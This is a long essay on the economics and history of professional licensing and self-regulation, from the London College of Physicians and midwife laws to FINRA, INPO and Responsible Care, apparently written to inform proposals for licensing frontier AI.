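Adam Smith made part of this argument two years before *The Wealth of Nations*, in a September 1774 letter to William Cullen, a professor of medicine at Edinburgh. *Adam Smith on Medical Education and Related Matters* (Pearl, 1925) reprinted the letter. Cullen wanted the government to stop St Andrews and Aberdeen from selling medical degrees to people who had never studied there. He had asked the Duke of Buccleuch for help, and the duke wanted the opinion of Smith, his former tutor.

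Smith called the trade in degrees disgraceful but denied that it hurt the public. He argued that it increased the number of doctors and kept their fees down. If Oxford and Cambridge had kept the sole right to produce England's doctors, he thought, the price of "feeling a pulse" might have doubled or tripled from two or three guineas, and English physicians would probably have been the most ignorant in the world. "Monopolists very seldom make good work," he wrote. Pearl reports that Smith's letter ended Cullen's campaign.

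Smith's view conflicts with Akerlof's later premise. He believed people seldom trusted a man with their health merely because he was called a doctor, so a worthless title did little damage. His only evidence was his own observation, and a frightened patient in a strange city might have had little besides the title to judge by.

Adam Smith was less hostile to examinations. He told Cullen that the College of Physicians in London had advised several Edinburgh graduates to continue their studies, and that from his knowledge of some of these cases the refusals were "perfectly just". His main complaint was about rules that forced students to spend years and money at a particular university, whether or not they learned anything. That complaint applied to the College's rule that fellows needed an English degree, but a fair examination open to anyone would have met much of it.

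In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) went further and opposed licensing doctors altogether. He chose medicine because he thought the case for licensing was strongest there. He distinguished three kinds of control. Registration puts practitioners' names on a list. Certification lets people who pass a test use a title, but leaves everyone else free to practise. Licensing makes it an offence to practise without permission.

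Friedman thought certification answered nearly every argument for licensing based on patients' ignorance. Patients would know which doctors had passed and could decide whether to pay more for them. If certified doctors became too exclusive, their prices would rise and patients would go to uncertified practitioners. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland also accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification would have changed little for Londoners who already could not afford a physician, but the College could not have jailed the barber-surgeons and apothecaries who treated them.

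Friedman's main example of abuse was the American Medical Association. Nearly every state required doctors to have graduated from an approved medical school, and the states' lists of approved schools matched the association's. During the Depression, the association's council wrote to the schools saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly. Within a year or two, every school had cut its intake. He took this as strong evidence of the association's power, though the Depression may also have left fewer families able to pay for medical school.

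Milton Friedman believed that licensing would almost inevitably give an occupation a monopoly, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this result". His examples do not prove so strong a claim, because they show how doctors kept control when the state copied their list of approved schools, but not what would happen if a state kept its own list.

### What prison adds

A licensing requirement restricts entry only if people without a licence expect to be worse off for breaking it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of an offence with what he could gain by using his time in other ways. In the simplest version, the expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

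Suppose a man can earn £20 a year more from unlicensed medicine than from any other trade. If he has a one in ten chance of being caught each year and the fine is £10, his expected penalty is £1 a year, so he carries on. The fine would have to exceed £200 to deter him. But if everything he owns is worth £15, he can pay at most £15, and his expected penalty is at most £1.50 however large the fine.

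Prison can deter a man who has no money, because he still loses his freedom. If he dreaded a jail term as much as losing £50, and the chance of punishment rose to one in two, his expected loss would be £25, which is enough to deter him. At one in ten it would be only £5, so prison does not make up for a low chance of punishment. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought a higher chance of conviction deterred more offenders than a harsher punishment did.

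The College's bonds partly substituted for prison because they gave guarantors, such as Joan Thumwood's husband, a reason to stop the practitioner from practising. But practitioners who had no friend or relative with money could offer the College only a promise.

Stricter entry rules make unlicensed practice harder to deter. In the earlier example, a practitioner with a skill of 20 could earn 20 pence a day in other work. If he passed himself off as licensed, he would gain 80 pence a day under a minimum skill of 25 and 130 pence under a minimum of 50. The gain is larger under the stricter rule because that rule raises the price. If he had a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty needed to deter him from a day's practice would rise from 800 to 1,300 pence. A licensing body that restricts entry to raise its members' incomes therefore needs harsher punishments to keep others out.

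The size of the penalty also affects how carefully an offender behaves. If unlicensed practitioners knew of fines like Bayley and Besse's and expected to pay the same whether or not a patient died, the fines gave them a reason to avoid notice but no extra reason to avoid dangerous remedies.

### Profitable targets and dangerous ones

The College's share of the fines could distort its choice of cases. Suppose a regulator has time for one more prosecution, which will cost £2. It could prosecute a careful apothecary who treats wealthy patients and can pay a £10 fine, or a penniless healer whose remedies will seriously injure five people in the next year. Prosecuting the apothecary brings in £8 after costs and may send his patients to the regulator's members. Prosecuting the healer loses £2 but prevents the five injuries. A regulator that needs the money will be tempted to choose the apothecary.

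Smith noticed the same pattern in physicians' complaints, though he was not writing about fines. Stage-doctors, who sold cures to crowds, did not much anger physicians, because "they only poison the poor people", who would never have paid a regular physician. More reputable quacks angered them more, because they took patients who might have paid a physician's fee.

A regulator that keeps the fines it collects can also have a reason not to stop an offender entirely, since someone who gives up medicine pays no more fines. The College's long dealings with Edward Owen, who kept paying and kept practising, seem to fit this pattern. But the College also prosecuted poor people and once cancelled a pauper's fine, which does not fit a motive of income alone.

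Giving the money to someone else does not necessarily solve the problem, because the private informers who could sue under the Act of 1512 would also have preferred a defendant who could pay. A fixed budget and fines that go to the state would remove the financial temptation, but physicians running the regulator would still benefit from having one fewer competitor.

### Harm to people who did not choose the seller

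Most of these models concern a customer who buys something bad. Friedman thought that if an incompetent doctor harmed only his own patient, the state had no reason to intervene, because the two had made a voluntary bargain. He accepted that the argument changes if the doctor's mistake starts an epidemic. The people infected never chose the doctor, and certification would not protect them, because patients might still knowingly choose a cheap, uncertified doctor.

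Suppose that, in the earlier example, every practitioner with a skill below 50 also does 60 pence of harm a day to strangers. Without licensing, this harm is greater than the combined gain of patients and practitioners. The best minimum skill rises from 25 to 50, because a minimum of 25 still admits 25 of the people who cause the harm. Practitioners would have chosen the same minimum of 50 to raise their own incomes.

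That agreement is a coincidence. If every practitioner, however skilled, did 120 pence of harm a day to strangers, the best minimum would be 85, which would leave only 15 people in practice. The practitioners would still choose 50, because neither they nor their patients pay for the harm. So a profession that sets its standard too high when its work puts only customers at risk may set it too low when the work also endangers other people. Frontier models could pose this wider risk, because criminals could use one to attack people who have never used it.

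Members have one advantage as regulators, which is that they can judge each other's quality more easily than customers or the government can. Gehrig and Jost (1993), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self-Regulation*, started from this assumption and found that if quality is the only thing the government does not know, a suitable law can do as well as any self-regulation. If suppliers also know other things the government does not, such as their own costs, self-regulation may be better. In a later version of the paper, Gehrig and Jost (1995) found that suppliers have more reason to form a self-regulating body when they are few and can monitor each other easily.

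This is a good argument for using members' knowledge, but it does not settle who should have the final say, particularly when third parties bear the harm. Members could examine applicants while an outside body set the standard and heard appeals. The outside body would need enough expertise of its own to notice when members were asking for more or less than safety required.

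## Whether licensing protected patients

Nobody knows whether a patient of the College's physicians was more likely to survive than a patient of an apothecary, a surgeon or a neighbour who knew about herbs. No reliable death rates by type of practitioner exist for Tudor or Stuart England. London's weekly counts of burials, called bills of mortality, eventually listed causes of death, but not who had treated the dead.

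The figures people did offer were guesses in support of a cause. In a petition of 1687, the midwife Elizabeth Cellier told the king that more than 6,000 women had died in childbirth over the previous twenty years, and that some 18,000 babies had miscarried or died soon after birth. She wrote that about 16,000 of these had "in all probability" died because midwives lacked skill (quoted in Forbes, *Regulation of English Midwives in the Sixteenth and Seventeenth Centuries*). Some of her totals probably came from the bills of mortality, but the two-thirds share she blamed on midwives was her own estimate.

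Historical comparisons can still show who could get treatment, roughly what it cost and what happened when enforcement stopped. The best evidence about deaths comes from much later licensing laws, particularly those for midwives.

### The shortage of physicians

The College's licence could protect only the people who saw its physicians, and there were never many physicians. The table uses Roberts's population and membership figures. Its last row assumes that every Londoner needed one consultation a year and that each physician worked 300 days a year.

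| | 1520s | Around 1617 |
|---|---|---|
| People in London | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| College physicians | About 12 | About 40 |
| People per physician | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Consultations per physician per day | 17 | 25 |

London's population grew fivefold in this period, while the number of physicians only slightly more than tripled. The city would have needed sixty physicians just to keep the poor ratio of physicians to residents it had in the 1520s.

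The shortage existed before the College had turned many people away, so the College did not cause all of it. According to Roberts, the reformers around Henry VIII copied the rules of Italian university cities and ignored London's lack of a university to supply trained physicians. But the College later made the shortage worse by refusing or delaying people such as Robert Allot, the Cambridge doctor who had not read enough Galen.

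Other healers treated most of the city. According to one contemporary book, about sixty women were practising medicine in London in 1562, several times the number of College physicians in 1538. Roberts notes that the vast majority of these women never appeared before the censors. Without unlicensed healers, then, most Londoners would have had no healer.

It is harder to say how much this shortage hurt anybody, because so many of the physicians' treatments were useless. Roberts cites the physician John Cotta, writing in 1612, among those who admitted that surgeons and apothecaries often practised better than university-trained doctors.

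The rules also added to some patients' bills. In the early seventeenth century a few College physicians joined the Barber-Surgeons' company and, for a fee, wrote prescriptions that gave surgeons legal cover to treat their patients with medicine. In one case the physician took 10 shillings for the prescription and the surgeon charged £62 for the treatment. The physicians may sometimes have given useful advice, but the prescriptions were mainly meant to satisfy the College.

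### London and the provinces

Outside London, licensing was looser and divided among several competing authorities, which Lambeth Palace Library's *Research Guide Medical Licences* (2021) describes as "quite separate". Bishops licensed physicians, surgeons and midwives, and Oxford and Cambridge issued licences as well as degrees. The College could license physicians for the whole country, but it had little power over those who did not apply.

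Bishops were more flexible than the College about whom they licensed. The Royal College of Physicians has found eleven women whom the Archbishop of Canterbury licensed to practise medicine or surgery between 1613 and 1696. The College had ordered Mrs Court to prison for practising as a woman.

Bishops did not license many people, though. In *Diocesan Licensing and Medical Practitioners in South-West England, 1660–1780*, Mortimer (2004) counted 38 licences in the records of the diocese of Exeter between 1568 and 1597, or about 1.3 a year. The rate was 2.8 a year from 1610 to 1627 and 2.6 from 1628 to 1641. Some local practitioners held licences from other authorities, so these are not totals for the area. Mortimer also describes a long disagreement among historians over whether a bishop's licence was a mark of proficiency or a sign of an essentially unregulated trade.

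If one licensing authority turned an applicant down, he could try another. In 1730 Arthur Jessop, a Yorkshire apothecary, planned to apply to both the College and the church authorities at York. If both refused him, he wrote, he would apply to Scotland, where he did "not doubt of succeeding". *Bred Up in the Study of That Faculty* (Harley, 1994), an article on licensed physicians in north-west England, describes his case and several others.

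This choice helped patients because no single group of rivals could keep a good practitioner out of work. In 1734 William Maynard of Wigan wanted a College licence because a competitor was threatening to prosecute him. The local baronet who wrote on his behalf said the competitor's only reason was that Maynard had gained a good reputation and taken his patients. The choice also let bad practitioners look for the least demanding examiner. John Tristram, a Worcestershire physician, complained in 1727 that bishops' officials licensed "many illiterate and ignorant Persons" for the sake of the fees. He also accused physicians of signing certificates for men who would practise only among the poor and so would not take the physicians' own patients. Harley warns that Tristram thought only Oxford and Cambridge men were competent, so his account needs some discounting.

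The College's own examination seems to have done some good in the provinces. In 1677 the College licensed Benjamin Temple, who had already practised in Wigan for three years, but told him to consult a more experienced physician in difficult cases. Temple then went to study in Holland. In 1723 the College advised Ottiwell Johnson of Lancashire to study more before he tried for a licence. It had little to gain by excluding either man as a competitor, because they worked some two hundred miles from its members' patients.

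None of this shows whether people were safer in London or in Lancashire. London was more crowded and had more plague, so its death rate would have been higher even with better doctors. Harley thinks reliable statistics on licensing in the diocese he studied may be impossible to get, because the clerks often failed to record who had shown a licence. The comparison does show that medical care did not depend on a single licensing body. In Bristol, the barber-surgeons resisted the bishop's attempt to revive licensing after 1660, and the city's medical trade still grew quickly.

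### What happened when enforcement weakened

The College's monopoly in London was weaker than usual during two periods. The first began in 1543, when Parliament allowed people who knew about herbs to treat common complaints. In 1545, a priest who practised medicine used the Act successfully in his defence. If the monopoly had been saving many lives, deaths might have risen after 1543 and fallen after 1553, when the College recovered its powers.

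No one can carry out that test, because the College began to keep proper records only in the 1550s, under its president John Caius, and the sweating sickness of 1551 would have hidden any small change in London's death rate. Few people had faced prosecution before 1543 anyway, so the Act may have had little effect on the medical care Londoners received.

The records that Caius started contain some evidence in the College's favour. In 1555 it acted against craftsmen and tinkers who were selling cures, and Roberts accepts that the public was "well served" by their removal. Roberts also says that, over time, fewer of the accused were real quacks and more were surgeons and apothecaries. The first prosecutions therefore probably protected patients more than the later ones did.

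The second period began with the civil war in the 1640s, when enforcement collapsed. Practitioners such as Nicholas Culpeper combined the work of physician, surgeon and apothecary. Roberts writes that this general practice became the normal form of medicine and "the testing ground of new ideas". He reports no resulting medical disaster, but war and epidemics killed so many people then that a moderate rise in deaths from bad treatment could easily have gone unnoticed.

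Apothecaries gained the most from the change. Their trade had been growing since the early 1600s, when new routes to Asia and South America brought many more drugs into London. A customer could describe an illness in the shop and leave with a medicine, or ask the apothecary to visit at home. By the time of Rose's case in 1704, Londoners of modest means depended on apothecaries.

Roberts calls the apothecaries' service "relatively cheap and efficient" and thinks how much they knew is largely irrelevant, since modern science would condemn both their mixtures and the physicians' theories. He is right that neither group had much effective medicine, but a dose of mercury could injure a patient whatever the theory behind it. The apothecaries' popularity is good evidence that their service was cheap and convenient, but weaker evidence that it was safe, because their customers could not easily judge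 safety.

### Plague and public advice

The College could also protect people who never saw one of its members. A dozen physicians were too few to treat a city of 60,000 but enough to advise its government. Ministers consulted the College during emergencies, asked it to investigate new questions such as the effects of smoking tobacco, and gave its members urgent public and military duties. In 1636, on the orders of Charles I, it published directions for preventing and treating plague, including cheap remedies that ordinary people could make.

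Roberts, who is generally hostile to the College, calls this public work the only useful function it ever performed. That seems too harsh, since the College also got refunds for some patients and had a dangerous pill banned. But he makes a good point that opposition to the College was strongest when it failed in its public duties, during the plagues of the 1630s and 1665, and that its importance declined in the eighteenth century as plague disappeared. People seem to have tolerated its privileges more easily when they got something in return.

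It is unclear how many lives the advice saved. Nobody knew that a bacterium caused plague or that fleas carried it, so the College could recommend a useful measure only by luck or from experience. The College also did not need a monopoly, or the power to jail surgeons, to give advice. The king needed only a group of learned physicians who could meet and agree on a recommendation.

### Midwives and the deaths of mothers

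The best evidence that a licensing law can save lives comes from the United States. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses figures on maternal deaths by state and year from 1900 to 1940. Twenty-two states required midwives to hold licences during this period, and the paper has figures from before and after the requirement took effect for eighteen of them. It compares the change in deaths in these states with the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same.

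The comparison is unusually clear for two reasons. Most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so a mother's survival depended heavily on that person. Midwives had also been unregulated before the laws, so the researchers could study the introduction of licensing itself, while most modern studies can look only at a slightly stricter rule in a trade that already has many rules.

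Anderson and colleagues found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or roughly 45 per 100,000 births, from an average of about 648 over the whole period. Midwives attended about 40% of American births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only those births, deaths among midwives' own patients fell by about 18%.

The researchers also tested other explanations. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall faster in the years just before a state passed its law. If the real cause had been a general improvement in cleanliness, deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unconnected with childbirth should also have fallen when states passed the laws, but they did not. In a separate analysis of 539 towns and cities from 1900 to 1917, the researchers found a similar reduction of 6.7%, though with less statistical certainty. States chose when to pass these laws, so some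 other cause remains possible, but the evidence is much stronger than any available for the College.

Even the mildest laws seem to have reduced maternal deaths. Mississippi officials judged a midwife on her character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether she was known to call a doctor in difficult cases, but required no examination or diploma. Maternal deaths fell by about 5% in states with basic requirements like these. The fall appeared larger in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference may have been due to chance.

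Doctors competed with midwives and campaigned hard for these laws, and some of them wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. In California, Washington and Wisconsin, state boards of medical examiners ran the midwives' examinations. Mothers still benefited, so a law can help the public even when a rival profession wants it. Doctors complained the most about dangerous midwives, but studies from the time found that mothers died more often when a doctor attended them than when a trained midwife did. Doctors may have attended more of the difficult births, which would explain part of the gap, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients.

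The evidence from Sweden and England is mixed. Pettersson-Lidbom (2015), in *Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, studied sharp changes in the number of trained and licensed midwives across Sweden between 1830 and 1894, and found that doubling their number reduced maternal deaths by 20% to 40%. The Swedish policy added qualified midwives, whereas the College spent much of its effort stopping people from practising. In England, trained midwives gradually replaced untrained local women and some doctors after the Midwives Act of 1902. According to *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook*, a study of births in Derbyshire, most assessments suggest that the training had little effect on the survival of mothers or babies.

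### Licensing in modern trades

Economists who study present-day licensing have mostly found higher prices and little improvement in quality. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) provides the broadest recent estimate. It uses a large national survey of workers that has included questions about licences since 2015, and concentrates on occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in neighbouring Wisconsin.

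They estimated that moving an occupation in a state from no licensing to full licensing raises wages by 15% and reduces the number of people working in it by 29%. The employment estimate is less certain. It ranged from 8% to 32% in their other checks, and the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

Kleiner and Soltas then used a model to compare the costs and benefits of licensing, inferring quality from what customers were willing to pay. Customers valued licensed workers more, but this offset only about 80% of the higher price. Workers also lost, because higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12%. The estimated loss to customers alone was small and could have been due to chance.

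Incumbents may still be better off under licensing, because many licensing laws exempt people who already work in the occupation and leave later entrants to bear the cost of training. Kleiner and Soltas note that this fits the common observation that established workers support licensing.

As Kleiner and Soltas say, these results do not apply to doctors, whom every state licenses. When they extended the pattern in their data to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that licensing raised what customers would pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. That figure is an extrapolation, because there is no state without medical licensing to use as a comparison.

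Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, measured quality more directly. They obtained records of more than a million requests for home-improvement work made through an American website. Customers on the site compare bids from electricians, painters and other tradespeople. The site displayed a badge once it had checked a worker's licence, usually a few days after the worker submitted proof. This let the researchers see whether the same worker won more jobs after the badge appeared.

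The badge made no detectable difference to a worker's chance of winning a job, but that chance jumped after the worker's first customer review appeared. In a separate national survey, fewer than 1% of people who had recently paid for home improvements named the licence among their top three reasons for choosing a worker. Some customers may have assumed that everyone on the site was licensed, but only 61% were sure that the person they hired was.

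The researchers also compared states with stricter and looser requirements for the same work. Where the rules were stricter, customers received fewer bids and paid higher prices, but they didn't give better ratings and weren't more likely to return to the site. Farronato and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version published in 2024 and added some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. Londoners in 1600 could judge a practitioner only by gossip and reputation, so a trustworthy licence could have been more useful to them than it is to someone hiring a painter online.

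### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference probably depends on how bad the service was before the law. Many American midwives in 1900 had no formal training, and a few lessons about clean hands could prevent a fatal infection. Most modern electricians are already competent, and an extra year of compulsory training may teach them little that a customer would notice. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier study of US Air Force recruits that fits this explanation. Recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, although there was some evidence that strict rules raised the price of basic dental work. The College's record may follow a similar pattern, if Roberts is right that it removed more real quacks in the 1550s than later.

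The content of the test matters at least as much. The American states taught midwives to keep clean, to interfere as little as possible and to recognise when a birth was going wrong. Deaths from childbed fever fell by about 8%, and deaths from other causes by about 7%, which suggests that midwives also got help sooner in emergencies. The College tested candidates on Galen, and knowledge of his work had no comparable connection with patients' survival.

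The College had a better model in London's scheme of 1423. *Medical Practice, Urban Politics and Patronage* (Colson and Ralley, 2015) describes its rules. A physician who took on a patient in mortal danger had to show the case to one of the scheme's officers within two or three days. Practitioners also had to treat the poor for free. The physicians and surgeons examined applicants, but the entry fee went to the City, and the mayor imposed the punishments. The scheme lasted scarcely a year, so nobody can tell whether it would have saved lives. But it dealt with dangerous cases, and with who should receive the money, better than the College's charter did.

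Rules about conduct can also work without a licence. North Carolina did not license midwives until 1935, but well before that it required them to wash their hands before touching a patient.

The studies provide the least evidence on who should set the standard. Elected legislatures passed the midwifery laws, and doctors or health officials often applied them. In modern American trades, many state bodies set the requirements. None of the studies compared a standard written by a profession's own members with one written by outsiders for the same work. Leland's prediction that a profession will set its standard too high is consistent with Kleiner and Soltas's results, but a cautious legislature could have produced the same results.

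### Rare disasters

None of the studies measures whether licensing prevents rare disasters. Farronato and colleagues warn that they may have missed "extremely rare but costly mistakes", and that customers' ratings probably leave out dangers that appear years later or affect other people. For example, a homeowner may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire ten years later.

A million records is a small sample for studying rare disasters. Suppose that one job in 100,000 ends in disaster and that strict licensing halves the risk. A researcher would expect five disasters in 500,000 jobs under loose rules, and two or three in the same number under strict rules. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, or reverse it. Maternal deaths were common enough to study properly. At the average American rate, 500,000 births would have led to about 3,240 deaths, and a 7% fall would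 have meant about 227 fewer.

Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody outside the transaction is harmed. They calculate that their conclusion would change only if licensing benefited outsiders at least about as much as customers, which they think is implausible for the trades they studied. Benefits that large are much more plausible for frontier models, so a training licence could be worthwhile even if it raised prices and customers saw no improvement. But researchers would struggle to show from past accidents that the licence was working.

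## How modern self-regulating bodies have performed

Some modern industries and professions still write and enforce many of their own rules, and a few have done so long enough to leave a useful record. American stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies each have a body or scheme that does this, as do British doctors. The four differ in how severely they can punish a member and in how much one member's failure harms the others.

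### FINRA and American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes several plans for governing frontier AI that are modelled on it. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises FINRA.

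FINRA does much of what the College's censors did. It examines people who want to enter the securities trade, inspects firms, and fines, suspends or bars those who break its rules. In 2025 it gave more than 322,000 qualification examinations, some for other regulators. People from member firms can help decide certain disciplinary cases.

Outsiders have a larger role in governing FINRA than they ever had in governing the College. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors. Ten come from the industry, one is the chief executive, and the rest are public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Three of these seats go to the 156 large firms and three to the 2,847 small firms. The board appoints the public governors from names its nominating committee recommends, so brokers help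 choose the people who are supposed to balance them. Since 2025 the board's chair has been the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage.

FINRA is also funded differently from the College. Its money comes mainly from fees on its member firms, and it must file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. Fines and similar income made up about 4% of its net revenue in 2025. FINRA can spend fines only with its board's approval and only for particular purposes, such as educating investors or building better systems for overseeing firms. This reduces the temptation that the College's share of the fines created, but may not remove it, since the member firms would otherwise have to pay for some of those systems themselves. In 2025 the board also returned $150 million in fees to the firms.

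The SEC can add to, change or delete FINRA's rules, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. A broker can also ask the SEC to review most penalties. FINRA's *Key Statistics* and annual report give its own figures for how often it used its main penalties.

| Year | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled | Repayment to customers ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 | 2 | $25.2 million |
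| 2021 | 269 | 386 | 1 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 | 7 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 | 5 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 | 4 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 187 | 235 | 1 | $17.1 million |

In 2025 FINRA barred or suspended 422 people, or about one in every 1,500 it oversees. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from 552 in 2024. The number has fallen steadily over the past decade, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). But Eversheds Sutherland also found that fines, repayments and surrendered profits rose by 77% in 2025, to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The fall in cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard, and it isn't possible to tell which from these totals.

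Executives of small brokerages have complained privately for years that FINRA goes after them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). The great majority of FINRA's members are small firms, so they would account for many of its cases even if it treated all members alike.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once, and previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and a draft of the same paper (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) found that 44% of those returned to financial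 services. Together, these figures imply that about 72 of every 100 advisers caught in misconduct either kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry.

Customers can look up a broker's history on a public website called BrokerCheck, but brokers can ask an arbitrator to erase a complaint from it. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the complaints that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on their merits. Brokers who won these cases were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face a new allegation, which suggests that not all the erased complaints were false.

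Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether erasing a record makes a broker behave worse. FINRA randomly selects a list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so who gets a clean record depends partly on luck. Brokers who won because of a lenient list went on to have more years with allegations than similar brokers who lost. Much of the increase came from complaints that they later had erased too. Some of those complaints may have been unfounded, so the evidence that erasure causes misconduct is weaker than the evidence that erased complaints help to predict it.

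FINRA's record shows that a self-regulatory organisation with real powers can still leave many known offenders in business and run a process that hides useful warnings from the public. It doesn't prove that a government agency would have done better, and the SEC was supervising FINRA throughout.

FINRA's harshest penalty for a firm is expulsion. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that almost every firm that trades securities has to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels must leave the industry. In 2022 FINRA punished the brokerage Alpine Securities for breaking its rules, and later tried to expel it. Alpine sued. National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) reports that in November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot constitutionally use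 such a power without government review.

The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a firm forced to close gains little from winning its appeal a year later, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. Bonham had the same problem when he sued over a week he had already spent in jail. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge. FINRA therefore keeps its present structure but must let the SEC review an expulsion before it takes effect, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*.

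### INPO and nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010), and nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members are the companies that run American nuclear plants. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, gave their number as 27.

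Reactor owners had strong reasons to care about one another's mistakes. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites research showing that investors marked down the shares of electrical utilities in general after Three Mile Island. It also quotes INPO's founding chairman, who said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly.

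The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mainly on inspections, in which its own staff and experienced employees of other companies that run plants watch how a plant operates and give it a numerical grade. The industry helps to develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says these inspections go well beyond those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

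INPO has no legal authority over the companies, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, pointed out. It relies on other kinds of pressure:

- **Chief executives.** They sit on INPO's board, and its inspectors brief them directly. At a yearly conference, INPO shows them a ranking of the companies from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
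- **Insurers.** James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.
- **The NRC.** INPO usually keeps its grades confidential, but it had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC by the time that King and Lenox wrote *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one of the cases it ordered a shutdown.

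Confidential grades probably make it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes. They also prevent people living near a plant from checking how INPO rates it.

Most writers on INPO consider it a success. Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account, credits it with a large improvement in safety. The economists Wolak and Taylor think nuclear power has managed risk better than finance has, and they partly credit INPO's monitoring and incentives. Jeff Place of INPO told E&E News that costs come down as plants improve, which would give owners a financial reason to follow INPO's advice.

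It is much harder to measure how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of plants outside INPO. The NRC was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island. The lack of another accident as serious is weaker evidence than it looks. If the United States would have had one such accident every 25 years on average without INPO, it would still have had about a 15% chance of going from 1979 to 2026 without another.

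INPO may also find it harder to keep up this pressure as the industry changes. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that INPO had not yet communicated much with some of the new reactor companies, many of which are designing very small reactors. A start-up has less reason to fear a poor ranking if its chief executive has never attended the closed session.

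### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster, but it created a much weaker scheme. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output.

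The scheme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly progress report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

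King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports of toxic releases that factories must file with the government, gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals, and judged each of 3,606 factories against others of similar size making similar products. Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to be members. Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

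The scheme may not have caused the slower improvement. When King and Lenox used a method that relied on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that too few companies joined or left for this method to give a precise answer.

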